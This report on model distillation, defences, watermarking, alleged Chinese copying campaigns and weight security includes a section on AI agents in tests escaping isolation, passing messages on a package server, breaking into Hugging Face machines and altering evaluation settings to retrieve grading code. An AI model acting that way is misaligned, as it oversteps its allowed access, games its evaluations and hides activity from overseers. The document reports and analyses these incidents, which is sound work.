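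On a set of school mathematics problems, the method could make students worse than if they had never trained on the teacher's answers, while the teacher still got 70% right. Making the teacher's choices more random could harm students as much, but it reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The defence also worked on a student from a different model family than the proxy. However, customers paying for a mathematics assistant probably won't accept 70% accuracy if the undefended model does much better.

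*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same models and 5,231 questions, but assumed a more careful copier. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training significantly improved the student's accuracy and required no extra queries. A copier can also ask the same question again after a bad answer. The paper therefore counts total queries separately from different questions, because repeating a question is often easier than finding another good one.

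Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning after distillation. They set the defence to reduce the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered answers were worse at first, but at the two lower settings they almost caught up after reinforcement learning. At the highest setting the damage lasted, mainly because the teacher had become very bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service. Their teacher had only 1.5 billion parameters and their student 0.5 billion. A large model might tolerate the changes better, but nobody has shown that it does.

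Newer versions are designed to reduce the harm to users. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the changes are hard to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the original method could make an answer switch languages partway through or leave broken fragments. It proposes a way to produce cleaner text, which is better for customers and leaves fewer obvious flaws for a copier to remove.

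*The Distillation Game* tested leading defences against students that gave more weight to the most instructive examples. These students recovered substantially more ability than students that treated all examples alike. Against them, computationally intensive defences had a much smaller advantage over a simple one that combines the teacher's predictions with a proxy student's. The simple defence also produced better reasoning traces for users. This is a reason to prefer defences that need less computation, though the paper also concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

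### Watermarks and monitoring

A developer that can't prevent copying may want to prove it using a watermark, a hidden pattern in its model's answers. Suppose the teacher slightly favours one of two equally good words, following a secret list, and a student trained on its answers learns to do the same. In 1,000 such choices, an unrelated model would pick the listed word about 500 times. If the suspected copy picks it 550 times, the chance that an unrelated model would do so at least as often is less than one in a thousand.

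*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes rewriting the teacher's reasoning before the user sees it. This has two purposes, to make the traces less useful for training and to put a mark into the student that the developer can later verify. Marking has an advantage over the other defences for honest users, because a subtle mark can leave the answers correct and complete.

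Javaheri and colleagues also point out that rephrasing often destroys subtle patterns. To escape detection, the attacker in *δ-STEAL* (2025) adds noise to marked answers before training on them. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a watermark would survive their inverter and further training. A surviving mark shows that the student was trained on the teacher's text, but not who collected it. Users post chatbot answers online, and a developer could train on them without knowing where they came from.

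The remaining option is to look for copying while it happens. A single request for the steps of a proof could come from a student, a mathematician or a copier, and Javaheri and colleagues argue that developers should examine groups of related requests instead. This is hard to do in time because copiers can spread their questions over many accounts. *Caliber* adds that heavy legitimate users send similar numbers and kinds of queries, so blocking every account that looked like a copier's would also block some of a provider's best customers.

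## Company and government reports of copying campaigns

Most public evidence that companies copy each other's models on a large scale comes from developers who monitor their own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and reports that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three had broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

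In September 2026, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages in the table are based on 92 days for May to July.

| Developer | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
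| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

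The September counts cover different lengths of time, so their total of about 190 million doesn't mean much. DeepSeek's count is about half of Moonshot's but covers two weeks instead of three months, so its daily average is more than three times as high. DeepSeek may have kept up that rate for months or only for those 14 days. The two reports also don't show that copying grew more than elevenfold between February and September. Anthropic may have watched for longer, become better at detecting campaigns, or noticed Alibaba, which accounts for four-fifths of the September total.

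The exchanges also differ in kind, so their number is a poor measure of how much training data a developer obtained. Anthropic doesn't define "exchange", but it is presumably one request and its answer. A mathematics question may take a single exchange, while an agent fixing a bug may need 50, each repeating most of the earlier text. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu during ten days in June and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were requests from its own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers.

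### What the developers wanted from Claude

The campaigns mostly sought help with coding, tool use and reasoning. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, reaching nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before answering by adding the same instruction to each request. According to Anthropic, Alibaba converted the results into training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also obtained reasoning that Anthropic had meant to hide, by exploiting a weakness in how Anthropic's API handled reasoning from earlier sessions.

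Some developers used Claude more for its labour than for its reasoning. DeepSeek had it grade answers against a scoring guide, which produces rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Claude doesn't normally answer such questions that way, so this isn't copying in the usual sense. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks, solve them and filter training data, and Alibaba used it to research the design of its own models. People could do all of this work, but more slowly and at much greater cost.

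Over one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers using coding agents made by other companies. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data.

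These customers lost control of their data, probably without knowing it. Anthropic says that one user, whom it believes to be affiliated with the Chinese army, thought they were using Kimi when they sent surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras. A request to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. The same practice could expose a system prompt, which accompanies every message. If our shop had rented Kimi during those ten days, Anthropic might have received the shop's $200 refund limit along with a customer's complaint.

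### Accounts, resellers and purchased transcripts

Chinese developers mostly reach Claude through resellers, which buy access in places where Anthropic allows it and resell it in places where Anthropic doesn't. Users call these services "transfer stations". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found them operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, GitHub and the messaging service Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Anthropic says that resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and also use stolen API keys. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller switches to another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

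Most of the resellers' customers aren't copying models. Many are probably students and programmers who want a good chatbot, and their traffic helps to hide that of the developers who are copying. ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes an April 2026 report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which found Taobao listings for Claude with 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, at a fraction of the official price. The committee also examined free software for rerouting requests between American models, including two projects that programmers had copied and modified about 11,000 times. It names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, and Peking and Tsinghua universities among the major customers of services built on such software.

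A large network can also make each account look ordinary. Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests went through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, though the accounts may have carried other traffic too. Many legitimate programmers send more than that in a morning. Zhipu was easier to notice because it sent 770,609 exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. These figures show why Anthropic tries to connect accounts to an organisation instead of judging them one at a time.

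A developer can avoid opening accounts by buying other people's conversations with Claude, which some resellers save and sell. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts from such vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although MiniMax presumably wants people to use its own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect conversations. A desire to profit from reselling could also explain the choice of models, but it doesn't explain the hidden ownership as well.

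Purchased transcripts make copying harder to measure. The original user may have asked an ordinary question through a reseller with no connection to SenseTime, so Anthropic's logs would contain the exchange but nothing linking it to the eventual buyer. This may be why Anthropic's report gives no count for SenseTime.

### How Anthropic identified the developers

Anthropic traced the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, servers and request metadata (technical information sent with each request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. The timing of the MiniMax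 traffic matched that company's public product roadmap, and nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Some of these clues are much stronger than others. Shared payment methods suggest that one organisation controls a group of accounts but don't identify it. Moving quickly to a new model is weak evidence, because many ordinary customers do the same. Metadata that points to named employees is far better evidence of who sent the requests, but it doesn't by itself show that they were collecting training data. Engineers at AI companies also use Claude to write software, which breaks Anthropic's rules if they do it from China but isn't distillation.

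Resellers make attribution harder because one account can serve several companies. Anthropic found that some accounts used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an unrelated investigation of biological research, an account that had drafted a grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unconnected customers. Counting all the traffic from a shared account as one developer's would overstate that developer's campaign, possibly by a lot. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic on shared accounts.

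The content of the requests is the best evidence of their purpose. If millions of requests for unrelated tasks all instruct Claude to write out its reasoning in the same fixed format, it is hard to explain them except as an effort to collect training data. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training, so Anthropic could see parts of the process that a provider normally can't. Anthropic states that Alibaba used the transcripts to train Qwen, but doesn't explain how it knows. Alibaba also used Claude for model development, and those requests may have shown Anthropic where the transcripts went.

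Anthropic rates its attributions as "high confidence" and has published a few sample prompts, but outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the logs, which contain customers' data and would help copiers avoid detection, but an independent auditor could examine them in private. Until one does, readers have to trust a company that competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them advanced chips. The detail in the September report makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented its account, but errors in the counts, or a habit of classing all unauthorised use as distillation, would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

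### Reports by OpenAI and Google

In a letter of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI described signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026) and said that DeepSeek was using new ways to disguise the activity. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed methods of getting around OpenAI's access restrictions and collecting answers systematically.

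Google's security researchers covered adversarial distillation in a threat report in early 2026. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood cited the report to support the statement that all the major American developers, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. Accusations from several competitors are more convincing than accusations from one, especially when they concern the same developer. But the companies share information about suspected copiers, so one company's mistake could appear in another's report.

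Claude may look like a more popular target than it is because Anthropic publishes more figures. The Taobao listings do suggest that unauthorised users want Claude more than any other American model, but those buyers mostly want to use it, and a developer collecting training data might have different preferences.

### The White House and the security agencies

The American government adopted the companies' accusations on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4. It said the government had information that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The memorandum named no companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*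 (2026) described the entities as "China-backed", which goes beyond the memorandum's wording, since a company can be based in China without acting for the state.

In NSTM-4, the government promised to share information with American developers about campaigns, help them coordinate, work with them on good defensive practice, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The first three measures are modest, and the fourth is vague. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs.

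A State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military AI that also ordered the protection of advanced models from foreign copying, as The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports. In July, after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to build K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

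The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September as advisory AA26-251A. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they don't say it ordered them.

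Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report, which adds Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, and the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs. The agencies presumably also have their own intelligence, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and skills those companies targeted without giving the evidence.

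The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but at least two of them came out after that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had published V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but no update could have used Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Most likely, somebody merged lists from different periods. That wouldn't disprove the campaign, but it is a careless mistake in a document whose readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

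The claim about Kimi K3, the best-known accusation of the year, also needs more support, because it has so far had less published evidence behind it than the campaigns against Opus. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train the model. Anthropic describes Moonshot's campaign at length but mentions only its own Opus models as targets. The Fable attempt it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic may have left out a case that the government was still investigating, or the agencies may have learned of it elsewhere.

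The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they find with other providers and cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers is risky for honest customers, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying might receive worse answers without being told. If the developer blocked the account instead, the customer would at least know to complain.

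Politics may have affected the timing of these documents. NSTM-4 appeared shortly before a planned visit by Trump to Beijing. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that the advisory came out when it did because of upcoming talks between the two countries on AI security. Governments often publish accusations, including accurate ones, when doing so is useful, so the timing is a reason to examine the evidence closely but is little help in judging whether the accusations are true.

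### Proposals in Congress

On 22 April, the day before NSTM-4, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess model extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. To become law, it would still have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. The committee had called in its own report for heavier civil and criminal penalties, arguing that companies treat the existing ones as a cost of doing business.

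The executive branch can act without a new law, for example by putting a company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argued in October that the administration already had several tools for countering distillation. Sanctions would probably hurt Alibaba, which does business around the world, more than a small company that can change its name. They would also require the government to decide who is responsible when a developer bought its transcripts from a vendor that had bought them from a reseller.

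### Whether copying answers is theft

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. This general denial doesn't address any particular campaign. In 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. DeepSeek's answer covers only R1 and predates the 2026 disclosures, so it could be true even if everything Anthropic says about July 2026 is also true.

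Another defence is that the copying happened but was not theft. Developers distil models all the time, and even American officials call the technique legitimate. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that it plays "a vital role" in open innovation. He objects to distillation that is large-scale, covert and aimed at proprietary technology. Covertness is a better test of wrongdoing than scale alone, because a company may run millions of queries with permission. Someone who opens accounts with stolen cards commits fraud whatever they do with the answers, and a company that secretly sends its customers' messages to a competitor also wrongs those customers.

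Those arguments don't cover every case. SenseTime allegedly bought its transcripts, and a buyer who never accepted Anthropic's terms of service may not be bound by them. Copyright offers limited help because American law requires a human author, which a chatbot's answer may not have. Trade-secret law is hard to apply to text that the developer deliberately sends to customers. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate because developers try to conceal them. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property says that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear basis for a claim.

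Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that Washington describes American labs' training on the world's writing as fair use, but Chinese labs' training on American models' answers as a malicious attack. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission. Developers can reply that reading a public web page differs from defrauding a paid service. That defence works for public web pages but not for books that a developer obtained from pirate sites, and it does not address whether creators agreed to training on their work.

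The objection is strongest against the word "theft". A company that says training on other people's text is lawful can't easily claim that training on its own model's text is stealing. It can still complain about fraud, broken contracts and evaded restrictions without contradicting itself. Most of what Anthropic reports falls under those complaints, which don't depend on who owns a chatbot's answers. Fedasiuk's title uses "freeriding", which fits the economic complaint better. The developer still has its model, but a competitor has avoided part of the cost of building one.

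### How much copying explains Chinese progress

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid advances of Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The security agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development, citing its scale and sophistication. The scale shows how much effort the companies put into collecting answers, but it doesn't measure how much those answers improved their models.

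The February figure for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, makes the stronger claim doubtful, at least for the campaign that Anthropic saw. It is only 15 times the number that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiment on copying reasoning, which produced modest gains in a small model. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI, or from Claude at other times. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, by contrast, could plausibly have affected most of what Qwen does.

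A small collection can also matter more than its size suggests, because reinforcement learning can build on what distillation started, as Javaheri and colleagues found. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns could therefore have helped a great deal, but how much they did help depends on how good the Chinese models already were and what else their developers did. These companies all had pretrained models, thousands of chips and engineers who knew how to use them, which copying answers doesn't supply.

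The advisory also says that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The figure leaves out a lot, as DeepSeek itself said, but the price of queries is unlikely to be the most important omission. At the 1.7 cents per query that Zhang and colleagues paid for a small OpenAI model, 10 million queries would cost about $170,000. A larger teacher would cost more. The agencies' criticism makes better sense if "true cost" means what American developers spent on creating the abilities shown in the answers. On that view, DeepSeek's figure shows how little a follower can spend to catch up, but it is a much poorer guide to the cost of developing those abilities first.

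Government documents don't quite agree about how well the copying works. NSTM-4 warns that foreign companies can release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", which implies that the copies are worse than they look. If so, part of China's apparent progress isn't real. The advisory, however, treats the progress as real and distillation as its main cause. A model could be both improved by copying and overrated, but somebody would have to measure both effects to know how large either one is.

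The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers, and compare the results. Only the accused developers could do this, and they have no incentive to publish the outcome. Outsiders have looked for indirect signs, such as a model naming the wrong company as its developer, which some models did in tests by Zheng and colleagues. A model can learn this error from chatbot conversations posted on the web, so the error is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign and does not show how much a campaign contributed to the model.

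The dispute matters for export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Some people take the success of Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic argues that the models owe part of their success to copying, and that the controls limit copying too because doing it at scale requires advanced chips. The claim about chips is only partly convincing. Sending questions to Claude takes hardly any computing, and training on the answers takes much less than building a frontier model from scratch, but the reinforcement learning that follows does need many chips. If distillation lets a company reach the same level with fewer chips, it weakens the controls without making them useless.

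## Incident records and expert assessments of weight security

In at least three well-known cases, people obtained a model's weights rather than imitating the model through distillation. In other cases, people took related secrets or used a restricted model without permission.

| Incident | What got out | Who was responsible | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights of an image model, and source code | An intruder | Somebody posted the files online |
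| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents about chips and data-centre software | An employee, Linwei Ding | Criminal charges in 2024 |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights of four language models | Probably someone with permission to have them | Somebody posted the files online |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | An outside hacker | A newspaper report in 2024 |
| Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Compressed weights of a language model | A customer's employee | Somebody posted the files online |
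| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, but no weights | Suppliers' contractors | An outside tip to Anthropic |

### Leaked weights

On 6 October 2022, someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures and had just launched an image generator. The thief took about 50 gigabytes of files, including source code and the weights of the image model, which NovelAI had made by training Stable Diffusion, a free model, on anime illustrations. The files soon spread through file-sharing networks. Many hobbyists ran the model on gaming computers, and some merged its weights into models of their own, so NovelAI had no practical way to get its work back.

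In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, so people could get the weights without breaking into Meta. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had them.

The Mistral leak also came from outside the developer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded "miqu", a 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which may help a developer trace a leak.

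*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, referring to LLaMA and miqu. This overstates how capable both were relative to other models. OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 eleven days after the LLaMA leak, and Mistral had better models than miqu by the time miqu leaked. Meta also let anyone download LLaMA's successor in July 2023, so it is hard to identify any lasting damage to Meta. These cases are better evidence about how weights leak than about how much a theft would harm a leading developer. In two of the three cases, the developer had given the files to outsiders and relied on all of them to keep the files private.

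### Thefts of designs and data

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed new technology, and took details of the company's designs. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach but not the public. Some employees worried that if a private individual could get in, a foreign government could too, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us*. They were right about the forum, but a company can protect its weights much better because fewer of its staff need access to them.

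OpenAI later tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. It sped up this work after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports.

In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading them to a personal account. He took more than a thousand files about the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train and run large models. Meanwhile he was working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

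Ding took files describing how to build the machines that produce weights, but not the weights themselves. The files would have been useful mainly to an organisation that could afford a data centre. The case shows how long an employee with ordinary access can keep copying documents before anyone intervenes, but it is less informative about weight theft because far fewer people need to copy weights.

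Suppliers also hold valuable secrets. In 2026 hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CAIS's *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*. Such data can stay useful longer than a model trained on it.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. The company found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which grade AI answers, had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.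 According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody reached the weights or any customer's data.

Anthropic could end this misuse by cancelling a key, but the contractors could still have kept any answers they had collected. For this reason, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* regards distillation as the most worrying use of the key. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires, among other things, roughly 10,000 transcripts. That comes to about 714 a day over two weeks, which software could easily collect through one key. No public evidence suggests that the contractors did this.

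### No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights

By 5 December 2026, no developer, court or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had broken into a leading AI company and stolen the weights of one of its best models. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

The public learned about all three weight leaks because somebody posted the files. A competitor or an intelligence service that wanted to use a stolen model would keep it private. The owner might not notice the theft either, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic learned about the misuse of Mythos from a tip, and Ding copied files for about a year.

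A company that discovers a theft may not announce it, just as OpenAI did not announce the breach of its internal forum. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report weight thefts to regulators, but not to the public.

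A small calculation gives an idea of how little the silence is worth. Suppose that somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a theft took place last year, and that the public would have heard about 30% of such thefts by now. After hearing nothing, they should lower their estimate to

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%

If the public always heard about thefts, the estimate would fall to zero. Both starting figures are guesses, and the second, the chance that the public hears about a theft, depends on the thief. A hobbyist who steals weights will probably share them, so the lack of reported thefts is decent evidence that hobbyists haven't taken any from the leading companies recently.

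### AI agents as intruders

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and combined them with flaws in the site's own systems.

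The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained administrator control of one computer cluster. They obtained credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories. None of these were model weights, but the site stores private models for its customers, and a human intruder with that much access might have looked for those models.

The agents had the narrower goal of doing well on their tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and found in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tests, more than to steal the answers. On 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

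OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the package server since May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. Testing resumed three days later with some of the flaws fixed, and the next day agents found another way out. OpenAI did not connect the activity to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A spy who copied weights slowly would have given OpenAI far fewer warning signs than these agents did.

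There were other incidents like the one in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests because a supplier had misconfigured the test environment. ai.rud.is reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that month, 10 of 122 attempts at one challenge led to unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. These models, too, were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

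People can also use such models to attack AI companies. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers at a small Indian security firm had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. This makes it harder to judge attackers by team size, which matters for the best-known method of assessing weight security.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

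RAND defines five classes of operation by the people, time and money available to the attacker, then five security levels to match. The figures below are rough upper limits for one operation.

| Attacker | Resources | Level meant to stop most attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
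| Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agency on an ordinary operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
| One of the most capable state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

The gaps between the levels vary widely. A state agency on a top-priority operation may spend a thousand times as much as a crime syndicate, and states can also intercept communications, pressure companies and protect their hackers from arrest. RAND therefore defines SL5 cautiously, as security that a company could plausibly claim would stop most such operations.

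RAND lists 38 attack vectors. Some exploit software flaws or stolen passwords. Others involve getting into a building, tampering with equipment before delivery, or bribing an employee. For most of them, RAND found a real attack that had used the same method against some digital system. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to appear soon, or because several experts said that states already used them in secret.

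The list of attack methods therefore has a firm basis, but the estimates of which attackers could use each method are less firm. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six in government security. Experts first scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. In later rounds they saw RAND's draft scores and suggested changes, and some then discussed the scores in workshops. The published scores are rounded averages of the experts' opinions.

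Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so a score may reflect few opinions. People who see a draft number also tend to stay close to it. RAND tried to reduce this problem by asking experts to focus on scores they disagreed with. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the experts put an attack's chance of working at 10% and the other half put it at 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes.

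The scores are also hard to combine into an overall risk. If an attacker tried all 38 methods and each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would work with probability

1 − 0.95³⁸ = 86%

Real attacks aren't independent, because a single measure such as isolating a network can block many of them at once. No one would try all 38 either. But the calculation shows why a company can still be at risk when each attack is unlikely to succeed.

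The estimates date from 2024, before AI agents could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If a gang of ten can now do work that used to take a hundred specialists, an SL3 system may no longer stop them. The levels still give developers and governments a common vocabulary, as RAND intended, and the list of attacks is probably less outdated than the scores.

### The December 2026 ratings

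On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3 and well short of what they would need against China.

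Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews and said RAND did them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a serious limitation because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company that requires two people to approve access to weights enforces the rule on every machine. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its protections don't cover "sophisticated insiders" or state attackers who use new software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic therefore concedes that it is below SL4. Outsiders can't see the details that would determine whether it is at SL3 or slightly below. There is less public evidence about the security of OpenAI's weights, but the July intrusions and the break-in by three researchers give some reason to doubt it.

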